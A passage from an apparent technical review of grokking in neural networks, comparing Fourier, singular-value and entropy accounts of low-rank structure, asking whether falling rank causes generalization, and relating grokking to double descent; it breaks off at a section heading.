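Mehendale and Chopra counted frequencies and singular directions separately in transformers that had grokked addition mod 97. On average, 4.2 frequencies held 90% of the embedding's Fourier power, which predicts about eight directions. They then kept only the strongest singular directions of each matrix and found the smallest number that preserved 99% of the test accuracy. The embedding needed 7.7 directions, the matrix that produces the logits 8.8, and the matrix leading out of the hidden neurons 8.7.

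The matrix leading into the neurons needed 13. The bound does not apply directly to this matrix, because neither its rows nor its columns correspond to numbers. Attention heads may also write the same wave in different directions, which would raise the count.

These counts describe the part of the weights that the network needs for accurate predictions. Keeping 99% of the embedding's sum of squared singular values took about 30 directions, but the network could lose most of them with little effect on accuracy.

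### Low rank without waves

A low-rank matrix can still contain every Fourier frequency. For example, a 7 × 7 matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank 1, but the column with that entry contains every frequency equally.

Relabelling the numbers gives another counterexample. Shuffling the rows of the one-wave matrix leaves its rank and singular values unchanged, but its columns generally stop being waves. Singular values therefore can't identify the ordering by exponents that makes the waves visible in multiplication.

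Some tasks may have no simple ordering. Xu found none for a² + b² mod 97. Xu also tried to predict how movement along the leading directions of the training path changed the network's activity, using waves suited to addition and to multiplication because a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab. The two kinds of wave together explained 3 to 4% of the variance. Adding their products raised this to 15 or 16%, so most of the structure remains unexplained.

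### Four meanings of "spectral"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "spectrum", which can refer to four different decompositions:

| Meaning | What researchers decompose | What one dominant value means |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier frequencies | weights or logits, listed by number | the list is close to a single wave |
| Singular values of weights | one weight matrix | the matrix mainly stretches one direction |
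| Eigenvalues of a kernel | a table that compares pairs of training outputs | training corrects one pattern of errors much faster than the rest |
| Singular values of a training path | a table of weight changes, one row per step | the weights move almost along a line |

In *Sparse spectra in learned representations of symmetries*, Abbott and Machta call a spectrum sparse when the network uses few of the possible frequencies. They reproduced this behaviour in much simpler networks. Pracher and colleagues' spectral theory is about kernel eigenvalues, and Xu's spectral edge is about the training path.

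The Fourier and singular-value descriptions coincide for a matrix whose entries depend only on a − c. Its singular vectors can be waves, and its singular values are the strengths of those waves. But the singular values may not reveal which waves are present, because when some of them are equal, the number of corresponding directions is well defined but the directions are not. If two frequencies have equal strength, their four singular values are equal, and any perpendicular set of mixtures of the four waves describes the matrix equally well. In the identity matrix, all the singular values are equal, so any full set of perpendicular directions will do.

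The training path and the network's activity do not correspond in this way. When Xu moved the weights along one leading direction, the changes in activity across all inputs had an effective rank of about 40, out of a possible 128.

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) uses another variant of "effective rank", which squares the singular values before converting them to shares. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety of 0.1, this lowers the result from 16.8 to 1.1. The two versions agree when all the nonzero singular values are equal, as in both 7 × 7 matrices.

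### Parity, where the descriptions agree

On strings of +1s and −1s, the Fourier modes are products of chosen entries, such as x₂ or x₁x₃x₄, with one mode for every possible set of positions. The target in sparse parity is a single mode. With 40 inputs there are 2⁴⁰ modes, about 1.1 trillion.

The six-neuron network that Merrill and colleagues constructed can also be described by one Fourier mode or by three directions in its first-layer weights. The first-layer matrix has six rows and 40 columns, but only the three columns for the hidden inputs have nonzero entries, so its rank is at most 3. The rank is exactly 3 because the rows for h₂, h₃ and h₅ are independent. For the trained networks, the limit of 3 holds only if the surviving neurons ignore the other 37 inputs, which Merrill and colleagues did not check. Without that condition, having six neurons guarantees only a rank of at most 6.

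The agreement does not mean that training finds the simplest network by any of these counts. The four-neuron construction that training never produced has fewer neurons and a lower rank than the six-neuron network. Its first-layer matrix has rank 1 because its output depends on the inputs only through the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

### Many neurons for each frequency

A layer's rank can't exceed its number of neurons, so a layer with few neurons always has low rank, but a low-rank layer can have many neurons. Nanda and colleagues' transformer for modular addition had 433 single-frequency neurons for its five key frequencies, including 44 at frequency 14, so it was sparse in frequencies but not in neurons.

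Other networks have simple neurons but are not sparse in either sense. The network of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies, with about 47 neurons for each. The bound allows a rank of 22 in a matrix with 23 rows, so it hardly limits the rank. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports the same pattern for adding four numbers mod 47, where 2,944 neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

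Mehendale and Chopra measured the rank of such a network directly. They trained plain networks with 128 neurons that square their inputs on addition mod 97. After grokking, most neurons were close to a single wave, but 45 of the 48 frequencies were needed to cover 99% of the Fourier power in the first layer. That layer's effective rank was 104 out of 128. Because the layer reads a and b through separate weights, each frequency can take up four directions instead of two. Forty-five frequencies would therefore allow 180 directions, more than the layer's 128 neurons, so the number of frequencies doesn't limit the rank here.

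The loss function helps explain why these networks needed so many frequencies. They were trained with squared error to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, which is the pattern of the identity matrix. Leaving out one frequency changes that matrix by √(2/97), or about 14%, of its norm. Cross-entropy does not require an exact match, and plain networks trained with it needed only 70 to 81 directions to keep their outputs within 10%, compared with 122 to 127 under squared error. The transformers still needed far fewer. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the remaining gap to architecture, because a transformer's embedding confines the input to a few directions before it reaches the neurons.

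Training can also move these measures in opposite directions. The networks that Sager and colleagues trained with equalized gradients relied on more frequencies and more neurons than ordinary networks did. Keeping only the six strongest of the 15 input frequencies left 86% test accuracy in ordinary networks and 69% in the equalized ones. But individual neurons became simpler, as the average share of a neuron's Fourier power at its strongest frequency rose from 67% to 88%.

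### Differences of basis and differences of cause

Rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer preserves the rank and norm of its weight matrices but changes the number of active neurons, because each neuron is one coordinate and the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. The number of frequencies depends on the order of the inputs, and the task determines which order is useful. Some apparent disagreements are therefore only about the choice of basis, such as "five frequencies" versus "rank 10", or a wave's growth in the weights versus its growth in the kernel.

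Grokked networks can also differ because they have learned nearly the same representation in different coordinates. Mehendale and Chopra compared their 15 plain networks and found that the strongest frequencies hardly overlapped and the leading weight directions overlapped no more than random ones would. They then fed one network's hidden activity to another's output layer. Accuracy was 1.0%, which is chance, but it rose to 95.8% after they rotated the activity to fit the second network, using only training inputs to find the rotation. The same procedure reached at most 1.4% for networks trained on multiplication or on random labels.

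A change of basis cannot account for the difference between Sager and colleagues' ordinary and equalized networks, which use different numbers of neurons. It also cannot show what causes generalization. The growth of a few neurons, the removal of the memorized solution by weight decay and a bias toward fewer directions could each produce the same finished network, but these explanations predict different results from interventions during training. Limiting the rank early should make the network generalize sooner if low rank drives generalization. The limit need not help if low rank only reflects the small number of frequencies, because a matrix of rank 10 can use any ten directions, including ones unrelated to the five pairs of waves.

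## Does falling rank cause generalization or follow it?

Rank falls at about the same time as test loss, and at least two explanations are consistent with that correlation. Training may push the weights toward so few directions that the network can no longer store the memorized answers, which would make falling rank a cause of generalization. Or the network may generalize for another reason, and its rank may fall because weight decay removes directions needed only for memorization.

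Timing can help show whether falling rank causes generalization or follows it, since a cause has to start before its effect. Networks that memorize but never grok show whether rank falls without generalization after long training with weight decay. The strongest test is to limit the rank early and see whether the network groks sooner.

### When the rank falls

Mehendale and Chopra made all three comparisons. They trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition mod 97, and 29 of them grokked within 25,000 steps. All of them memorized the training data within 250 steps, but grokking began anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000, so the timing of the fall in rank can show whether it is tied to memorization or to generalization.

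The researchers mainly tracked the matrix leading into the hidden neurons, whose effective rank fell twice. The early fall had nothing to do with grokking. By step 4,000, weight decay had shrunk the random starting weights to about 2% of their size, and the effective rank had dropped to about 60% of its initial value. The researchers therefore counted only changes after that step. The later fall was steepest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset was early or late (correlation 0.99). If memorization had triggered the later fall, it would have come at about the same step in every run.

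However, the later fall began before the onset, by about 1,900 steps on average, when test accuracy was around 34%. By the time accuracy reached 95%, 37% of the fall was complete. In 28 of the 29 networks, accuracy had already passed 10% when the fall began. So in these transformers rank falls during the transition, and the timing alone is not enough to rule out that falling rank and rising accuracy reinforce each other. The timing is evidence against a long fall in rank that prepares the way for generalization.

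Seven other runs memorized without grokking. Their effective rank fell by 15 to 23% after step 4,000, compared with about 60% in the networks that grokked. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which could explain part of the difference. The seventh had the same weight decay as the grokking networks, and its rank fell by only 15%. At step 15,000, that network needed 81 directions to account for 99% of the matrix's sum of squared singular values. Networks that had not yet reached their onset needed 67 on average, and those past it needed 22. Long training with weight decay is therefore not enough to produce the low rank.

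The same runs weaken the case for Fourier structure as an early warning. Mehendale and Chopra measured how periodic the embedding was by summing the fourth powers of its normalized Fourier strengths, which gives 0.5 for a single wave and 0.02 to 0.03 for random weights. This number rose well above its early level before nearly every onset, but it also did so in all seven transformers that never grokked. It also rose in all five plain networks trained on random labels.

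The order of events was clearer in plain networks with 128 squaring neurons. Their effective rank began to fall after the onset in all 45 runs across three tasks, about 6,400 steps later on average. The size of the fall depended on the training settings. With a weight decay of 0.01, the networks grokked near step 12,700 and their rank later fell by 9.7%. With a weight decay of 0.1, they grokked near step 13,400 and their rank fell by 0.5%. These networks can evidently generalize with almost no fall in rank.

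Other studies also place much of the fall in rank after grokking. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu compared the two largest singular values of the query matrix, which helps determine how strongly attention weights each input. The gap between these values is in the weights, unlike the shrinking gap that Xu measured in the updates. On the bracket task, the two values started at about 1.39 and 1.36. The gap was still small when the network grokked, then kept growing for thousands of steps and reached as much as 1.89. The pattern was similar but weaker on the command task. Without weight decay, the gap stayed small throughout. Xu concludes that weight decay compresses a network that has already generalized. This revises an earlier account, based on modular arithmetic, in which the two values separated before grokking.

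*At-Grok Is Not Converged* reports an even longer lag. In plain networks trained on addition and multiplication mod 59, the embedding's effective rank at the onset of grokking was three to five times its final value, and it took about 17,000 to 18,000 more steps to settle. In a transformer, the rank at the onset was 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. Measuring rank at the onset can also miss differences that show up later. Two groups of networks, trained with slightly different fixed weight norms, had ranks of 46 and 48 at the onset but 42 and 12 after long training.

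The lag also depends on architecture. In a transformer without normalization, 87% of the total fall in rank was complete by the onset of generalization. Adding layer normalization, which rescales each layer's activity to a standard mean and spread, reduced this to 25%. But these percentages are measured from random initialization, so they include the early decay that Mehendale and Chopra set aside. Measured the same way, the share of the fall before the onset in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers is about 68% rather than 37%, so the 87% figure is weak evidence that low rank came first.

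### Why growing margins distort the count

The number of singular directions that a network needs to keep its test accuracy can fall even if its computation hasn't changed. Suppose deleting a weak direction lowers the correct answer's logit by 0.1 and raises a wrong answer's by 0.1. If the correct logit was only 0.1 higher before the deletion, the prediction becomes wrong. If further training widens that margin to 0.5, the prediction stays correct after the same deletion, so the direction seems unnecessary even though it affects the logits as much as before.

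Mehendale and Chopra therefore made a second count, the smallest number of directions that keeps the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. In their plain networks trained with squared error, the two counts disagree:

| Training step | Directions to keep 99% of accuracy | Directions to keep outputs within 10% | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 (before onset) | 119 | 122 | 0.025 |
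| 20,000 | 65 | 122 | 0.470 |
| 100,000 | 89 | 127 | 0.611 |

The number of directions the network needs to preserve its accuracy falls by almost half after grokking and then rises again, but the number it needs to preserve its outputs never falls. Even an untrained network needs only 116 directions to preserve its outputs.

In the transformers, the narrowing was real. About 3,000 steps before the onset, each of the four main matrices needed 27 to 53 directions to preserve the outputs. At the onset they needed 11 to 17, and at the end of training 8 to 13. Mehendale and Chopra call this "subspace crystallization". For three of the matrices, the count had completed half its fall 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 60%. The network was then losing its memorized answers, in the phase Nanda and colleagues call cleanup.

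The narrowing comes slightly before the 95% mark by this count and slightly after it by effective rank, so whether compression precedes grokking in a transformer depends partly on the measure and the threshold. The Fourier circuit preceded the onset more clearly. Restricted loss, which measures how well the key frequencies alone perform the task, was halfway down nearly 2,000 steps earlier.

### Imposing low rank from the start

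One can cap the rank of a matrix W by writing it as a product AB and training A and B instead. The matrix into the hidden neurons has 128 rows and 512 columns. If A is 128 × 16 and B is 16 × 512, then W can't have a rank above 16, whatever values A and B take during training.

However, factoring W into A and B also changes how training works. A step in A and B moves W differently from a step in W itself, and in some networks the factorization speeds up learning. Weight decay on A and B also penalizes the sum of W's singular values. Mehendale and Chopra therefore needed a control with the same factorization but no effective cap on rank, so they set the inner dimension to 128.

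In their plain networks, factorization sped up grokking, and capping the first layer's rank slowed it down. An ordinary network reached its onset near step 12,500, a factorized network with no cap near step 1,700, and a factorized network capped at rank 32 near step 4,100. Without the uncapped control, low rank would seem to make grokking three times as fast.

For the transformers, five runs per setting gave these results:

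| Matrix | Cap on rank | Runs that grokked | Mean onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factorized | none | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Into hidden neurons | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
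| | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished solution needs about 13 directions in the matrix into the neurons and 8 in the embedding, so most of these caps were high enough to allow it. They still didn't help, and capping the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

Some capped groups have an earlier mean onset than their control, but these means leave out every run that failed to grok within 25,000 steps. A cap that turned slow runs into failures would therefore make the mean onset look earlier. Five runs could also easily miss a real speed-up of 2,000 or 3,000 steps, because onsets within a group typically varied by several thousand. The evidence that caps make grokking less reliable is much stronger than the evidence that they can never speed it up.

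Mehendale and Chopra also tried a softer method, a nuclear-norm penalty, in the plain networks. The penalty strength that worked best for lowering rank reduced the first layer's effective rank from 116 to 79 before the onset, and delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Weaker penalties made almost no difference, and stronger ones prevented learning. These results are limited evidence about low-rank solutions, because the solution these networks learn uses nearly all of their directions.

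### The case for entropy as the driver

Truong and colleagues argue that a related quantity does drive grokking. They measured the activity entering a transformer's last layer rather than the model's weights. For 512 training examples, they calculated how the variance of that activity was divided among 128 perpendicular directions. The entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum, is 1 if the variance is spread equally across all directions and 0 if it is all in one.

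On addition mod 97, this entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, equivalent to a drop from about 44 equally strong directions to about 19. In all ten runs, a rapid drop in entropy came before the 99% mark, by 1,020 steps on average. The entropy's distance from 0.609 explained about half of the variance in the remaining time to grokking, whereas the total weight norm explained 7%. Entropy declined similarly in networks that learned to combine reorderings of five objects, but the test for a rapid drop detected one before grokking in only five of ten runs.

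The evidence for a fixed threshold is weaker. Truong and colleagues report that entropy fell below 0.609 before every network grokked, but 0.609 is the average at grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Because entropy declined steadily, a run that grokked at 0.654 can't already have passed 0.609. The lead of 1,020 steps also doesn't show that entropy fell before accuracy began to rise, because it is measured from when accuracy reached 99%. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, accuracy took roughly 740 to 960 steps to rise from about 60% to 95%.

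Their intervention is the main evidence for a causal role. At every training step, they mixed 90% of each example's activity with 10% of another's, and trained the network to answer correctly from both the original and the mixed activity. This delayed grokking from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average. The delay was even longer when they held the total weight norm to its usual course, so a change in the norm doesn't explain the delay. With the norm held this way, 28 of 30 networks grokked.

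But the mixing probably does not act on entropy directly. If examples are paired at random, mixing them multiplies the variance in every direction by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so each direction's share of the variance, and therefore the entropy, stays the same. Mixing must therefore affect entropy through the way the network learns. It also makes the task harder, because each mixed version contains part of an unrelated example. A harder task could delay both the fall in entropy and generalization without one causing the other. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for side effects such as altered gradients.

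They conclude that the collapse is necessary but not sufficient. In a plain network trained on addition mod 41, entropy fell to 0.15 but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, which supports the claim that collapse is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is less secure, because they describe mixing as preventing entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten networks in the basic mixing experiment grokked.

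### A low-rank penalty that speeds grokking

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) reports a speed-up from a soft penalty. Many modern transformers normalize the queries and keys that determine attention, so doubling the query matrix leaves the network's output unchanged. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same proportion, so it doesn't directly change what a normalized layer computes, though it can still affect how fast the layer learns.

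Li's alternative, like a nuclear-norm penalty, subtracts the same amount from each singular value. If a matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.1, ordinary decay might halve both, leaving their ratio at ten to one, while subtracting 0.1 from each removes the weaker direction. The subtraction can keep changing the computation after the network has fitted its training set and the loss gradient has become very small. Li scales the subtraction so that its overall size matches that of ordinary decay at the same setting.

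On addition mod 97 with 40% of the pairs for training, a two-layer transformer with this low-rank decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the same model with ordinary decay was still below 50%. The stable rank of the query and key matrices dropped from about 35 to about 3 in the first 500 steps, so low rank came before generalization here. With the low-rank penalty, the model also generalized from smaller training sets and over a wider range of decay strengths.

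Li presents the work as a preliminary draft, without repeated runs from different starting points, and does not claim to have shown that low rank causes generalization. The networks also differed in more than the type of decay, because ordinary decay acted on almost all the weights, including the embedding, while low-rank decay acted only on the attention and neuron layers. The strongest ordinary decay in the sweep was 0.05, compared with 1.0 in most of the transformer experiments above, and stronger decay might have narrowed the difference in results.

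Low rank in the query and key matrices may also have little to do with generalization. In Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers, the query matrix ended at rank 4 in every run, including those that never grokked. Their models' predictions depend only on attention from the last position, which always holds an equals sign, so each of the four heads needs only one query direction. Li's network has two layers, so this argument may not apply to all of it, but its ranks still need to be compared with those of networks that only memorize.

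### How far the results conflict

Distinguishing weights from activity resolves part of the disagreement. A matrix can have many strong directions while its inputs use only a few of them, so activity can become concentrated before the rank of the weights falls. Truong and colleagues also found that entropy fell as the leading directions of activity came to resemble Fourier waves (average correlation −0.82). Their early signal may therefore be the growth of the Fourier circuit. This fits Mehendale and Chopra's account, in which the circuit forms before the weights lose their unused directions.

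A cap also differs from a penalty because it removes directions from the start, and a network may need spare directions to find a solution that uses few of them. A penalty lets the loss gradient restore any direction that proves useful. The failure of caps therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from Li's penalty, particularly in normalized layers, where ordinary weight decay can't have the same effect. But Mehendale and Chopra's factorized transformers were under a similar soft pressure from weight decay on the two factors, and they grokked later than ordinary transformers. The factorization changed the training in other ways too, so the delay may have another cause.

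So far, falling weight rank looks more like a consequence of generalization than a cause in networks without normalization that learn modular addition. The question is open for normalized transformers, because Li's result is promising but rests on single runs.

A decisive experiment would train the same transformer, with and without normalization, in three groups that share their starting weights. All three would train identically until they fit the training set. Researchers would then apply low-rank decay to the first group and ordinary decay of the same size to the same matrices in the second. In the third, they would reset the relative sizes of the singular values after each step, which would stop the rank from falling but leave the singular vectors free to turn. If falling rank drives generalization, the first group should grok early and the third should grok late or never. If falling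 rank only follows generalization, the third group should grok at about the usual time. The researchers would also have to check that resetting the singular values didn't keep restoring memorized answers. They would need many runs, because onsets in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers varied by about 4,000 steps, and at that spread even thirty networks per group would only just reveal a difference of 2,000.

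## Are grokking and double descent the same phenomenon?

Power and colleagues thought grokking might be distinct from double descent. Davies and colleagues later argued the two are instances of one phenomenon. The answer depends partly on whether "the same" refers to the shape of the test curve or its cause.

### Reasons to keep them apart

In model-wise double descent, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold. In Power and colleagues' division run, test loss peaked near step 100,000, after roughly a hundred times as many steps as the network needed to fit its training set. That is about 11,000 passes through the 4,656 training equations in batches of 512. They gave this gap as one reason grokking might be distinct from double descent. The other was that they saw no dip in accuracy, though Davies and colleagues later found a small one. The gap is a weak criterion because it varies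 continuously with the size of the training set, so any cutoff would be arbitrary.

Epoch-wise double descent usually requires some wrong labels, whereas standard grokking experiments have none. Scarce data may play the role in grokking that wrong labels play in double descent, because memorizing correct labels also distorts predictions for other pairs.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, brought the two settings together by adding wrong labels to addition mod 113. They trained two-layer networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons on half the addition table, and test error showed model-wise double descent. They then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. Even after training with 80% wrong labels, a reduced network could get nearly all test pairs right, while the discarded part mainly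 reproduced the wrong labels.

Like a network that has not yet grokked, these networks therefore contained both a Fourier algorithm and memorized answers that obscured it. But the algorithm comes to dominate differently in the two cases. In grokking, the network can lose its memorized answers and still get every training example right. When some training labels are wrong, the network has to keep memorized answers to fit them. Test accuracy then improves in wider networks because they have room for both the algorithm and the memorized answers.

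Weight decay also seems to affect the two phenomena differently. It usually makes grokking happen sooner, and for composing permutations, Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the training data needed compared with most other changes they tried. In Liu and Lu's networks, stronger decay moved the interpolation threshold to larger sizes, so the second descent required a wider network. Both effects may occur because weight decay hinders memorization. That would help when memorized answers are the only obstacle, but delay a second descent that begins only once the network can fit all the wrong labels.

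### Effective parameters

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, looked for a quantity that behaves alike in both phenomena. They approximate a trained network as its starting output plus one small change for each of T training steps:

f_T(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σₜ ∇fₜ₋₁(x) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

The lazy approximation uses the starting slopes for all of training, whereas this one recalculates them before every step. Suppose the output is the product of two weights that both rise from 1 to 3, so the output rises from 1 to 9. Using only the starting slopes gives a final output of 5. Recalculating them once, halfway, gives 7, and recalculating them before each of twenty equal steps gives 8.8.

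With squared loss, each step changes a prediction by a weighted sum of the training errors. One can therefore trace how much each of the n training labels contributed to the final prediction:

f_T(x) ≈ s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ + c(x),

where c(x) comes from the network's outputs before training. For a set of m inputs, the number of effective parameters is

p = (n/m) · Σⱼ Σᵢ sᵢ(xⱼ)².

With 1,000 training examples, a model that always predicts the average label has one effective parameter. A model that averages ten labels for each prediction has 100 effective parameters, and one that copies a single label has 1,000. A high number means predictions depend heavily on individual training examples. The calculation doesn't need test labels, so researchers can compare the number for training inputs with the number for test inputs.

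Jeffares and colleagues first trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs. As the networks grew past the interpolation threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising for training inputs but fell for test inputs. They then repeated two grokking experiments, Kumar and colleagues' task with a squared target and a handwritten-digit task with unusually large starting weights. In both, the two numbers diverged as test error fell after the network had fitted its training set. Changes that delayed generalization also delayed the divergence.

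In both phenomena, predictions for new inputs come to depend less on individual examples than predictions for training inputs do. This is a common sign that a network generalizes well after fitting its data, but it doesn't identify the cause. The comparison is also limited because the double descent experiment varied network size, while the grokking experiments varied training time. Finally, the coefficients sᵢ depend on the labels, because the labels affect the weights at which the slopes are calculated. The measure therefore describes how one training run built its predictions, but doesn't show how they would change with different labels.

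### Competing circuits at different sizes

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues extended Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency account to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 113. Larger networks could memorize more random labels but needed fewer examples to grok. A network with hidden size 64 needed about 3,000 training pairs, and one with hidden size 32 needed about 4,000.

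Huang and colleagues use these two trends to predict how a network will train. If it is too small to memorize its whole training set, it memorizes part of it and can then reduce the loss only by learning something general. They call this "progression". If it can memorize everything but has too few training pairs for its size, it never generalizes, which they call "ungrokking" although these networks never grokked. With more pairs it groks, but near the border between these last two outcomes it reaches only middling accuracy.

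With few training pairs, networks of increasing size should therefore pass through progression, pure memorization and grokking, so test accuracy should rise, fall and rise again. With many pairs, they should skip pure memorization. The averages over 11 runs per setting followed this pattern:

| Training pairs | Final test accuracy as hidden size grew from 4 to 100 |
|---|---|
| 2,600 | rose, fell to zero at sizes 24 to 40, then partly recovered |
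| 3,000 | rose, dipped at sizes 28 to 36, then rose again |
| 4,000 | rose without a dip |
| 5,000 | rose without a dip |

They also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip. With 3,000 training pairs for (a + b)² mod 113, accuracy did fall to zero at a hidden size of 24.

None of these experiments used wrong labels, so model-wise double descent doesn't need them. The results also suggest that grokking and double descent are related but not the same. Double descent here is a curve across many networks, and grokking is how some of those networks train. The two rises in test accuracy have different causes. Small networks generalize because they lack the capacity to memorize, while larger ones generalize because the general circuit needs less weight norm. The total weight norm grew during generalization in progression and shrank in grokking.

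Huang and colleagues place the boundary between progression and grokking at the network's capacity to memorize, and Song and Ye's results test this. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Random answers for half the division table mod 113 take about 43,300 bits, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorize them. Yet some networks with more capacity than this still found the rule before they could memorize.

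Memorization slows steeply as the labels fill more of a network's capacity. Memorizing random labels took about 12 · exp(11.1f) epochs, where f is the share of capacity the labels fill. That is about 3,100 epochs at half capacity, but only 37 at a tenth. The size at which the two speeds matched predicted the start of consistent grokking better than capacity alone did.

So speed is the better criterion for that boundary. Song and Ye's main runs used half of each table, which is too much data to test Huang and colleagues' explanation of the dip. Huang and colleagues found no dip even at 5,000 pairs, or 39% of their table. With less data, relative speed isn't enough to explain the outcome, because a network that memorizes first may or may not generalize later.

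Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, distinguish where training ends up from how long it takes. They scrambled the symbols of addition mod 97 in ten ways, and all 30 runs on the scrambled tables memorized first and then generalized. About 93% of the variance in timing came from the random seed, while final accuracy was close to perfect. Another 24 runs used irregular tables in which each answer still appeared once in every row and column. Those networks fitted their training data but ended below 0.14% test accuracy. An account that unifies grokking and double descent therefore has to explain final accuracy as well as the delay.

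### Representation and readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, compared speeds within a network by dividing it at its last layer. The earlier layers, the encoder, turn each input into a list of numbers, its representation. The last layer, the readout, turns the representation into logits. They tracked both parts on addition mod 113, on composing permutations of five objects and on sparse parity with 40 inputs. For each task they trained a plain network and a transformer from three random starting points, using these main measures:

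- **Critical dimension.** They project the representations onto randomly chosen directions and test whether a flat boundary can still separate examples with different answers. The critical dimension is roughly the number of directions at which this works half the time. A lower number means that the answers are easier to tell apart.
- **Linear probe.** They freeze the encoder, train a new readout and compare its accuracy with that of the network's own readout.
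- **Kernel alignment.** They measure how closely the similarity of two representations matches whether the examples have the same answer. Higher alignment means that a new readout would start learning faster.

The critical dimension fell gradually, with 20 to 80% of its total fall on training inputs and 5 to 50% on test inputs coming before test accuracy started to rise. During this delay, alignment was higher for training inputs than for test inputs. The difference peaked around the time the network fitted its training set and faded as it grokked. It was much smaller in comparison networks whose training settings prevented grokking. Chou and colleagues conclude that the encoder improves slowly throughout, while the readout gets ahead of it and favours the training data. This contradicts the idea of a sharp switch from lazy to rich training.

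It doesn't contradict the milder claim that features change slowly at first, which is all Kumar and colleagues' conditions require. The percentages also include improvement from before the network fitted its training set. The test figures are more relevant because memorization can also make training inputs easier to separate. At the low end of 5%, nearly all the improvement came after test accuracy began to rise.

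#### Two examples with unusual training recipes

Chou and colleagues also examined a well-known case of grokking that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark reported in 2022 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The setup multiplies the starting weights by six and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Test accuracy rises late, but only to about 80%.

During the delay, the encoder got worse, as its critical dimension rose and the linear probe's accuracy fell. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network's own readout than for the probe. With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and these problems disappeared. Chou and colleagues therefore call the example spurious, meaning that the late rise in test accuracy comes from a poorly adjusted readout and a damaged representation.

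Their comparison changed the starting weights and the amount of data together. Jeffares and colleagues help separate the two effects. In their two-class version, switching to ordinary starting weights alone reduced the time to generalize from about 100,000 steps to about 100. They attribute the delay to the very large initial outputs that inflated weights produce, which the network first has to shrink. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* makes the broader point that researchers have produced standard grokking outside algorithmic tasks only by greatly inflating the starting weights. This reliance on inflated weights also weakens the evidence from effective parameters, since one of its two grokking examples was this digit task.

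The double descent example was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained for 4,000 epochs with up to 20% wrong labels. While test accuracy fell, the critical dimension rose, alignment dropped, and a linear probe did better than the network's own readout. When test accuracy recovered, alignment with the wrong labels overtook alignment with the correct ones. Without wrong labels, neither double descent nor the symptoms appeared.

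Chou and colleagues explain both phenomena by how fast the encoder learns relative to the readout. In their measurements, however, the encoder improved in the arithmetic and parity networks while test performance was poor, but deteriorated in the image network. In this respect the digit example is closer to double descent than to grokking on modular addition. Their account also does not explain why the image network recovered, because its test accuracy rose while the readout was increasingly fitting wrong labels. Kubo and colleagues raised the same problem for accounts based on learning speeds.

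### A shared pattern with different causes

The evidence supports a common pattern, in which a network first learns something that fits the training examples but generalizes poorly, and only later makes full use of something that generalizes well. The evidence doesn't support a common cause of the delay. In Heckel and Yilmaz's linear model, a feature is learned slowly because it varies little across the inputs. In Pracher and colleagues' networks, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), because weight decay drives the late change in features. That formula can't explain the recovery in Chou and colleagues' image network, which had no weight decay, since the predicted delay would be infinite. Grokking itself may have several causes. Power and colleagues trained their best-known division run without weight decay, and the digit network had to shrink its initial outputs.

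Modular addition with wrong labels would be a good task for testing whether the two have a common cause, because researchers can measure the Fourier algorithm and the memorized answers separately. They would first need settings in which test loss falls, rises and falls again during a single run, since Liu and Lu report double descent only across network sizes. They could then use the measured growth of the two parts to fit a formula for the delay in runs with only correct labels, and apply it with the same constants to the runs with wrong labels.

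If the formula predicted the second descent in test loss, and changing weight decay or one layer's learning rate shifted both grokking and the second descent as predicted, that would be strong evidence for a common cause. If halving weight decay doubled the grokking delay but didn't move the second descent, the two would have different causes, at least on this task.

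## Does grokking need weight decay, Fourier structure or a neural network?

Most explanations of the delay rely on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' best-known division run used none. Researchers have also produced late generalization with scrambled number symbols, with operation tables that do not come from any group, and with models that are not neural networks. These cases limit what we can conclude from a delay or a Fourier pattern.

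### The weight-norm argument

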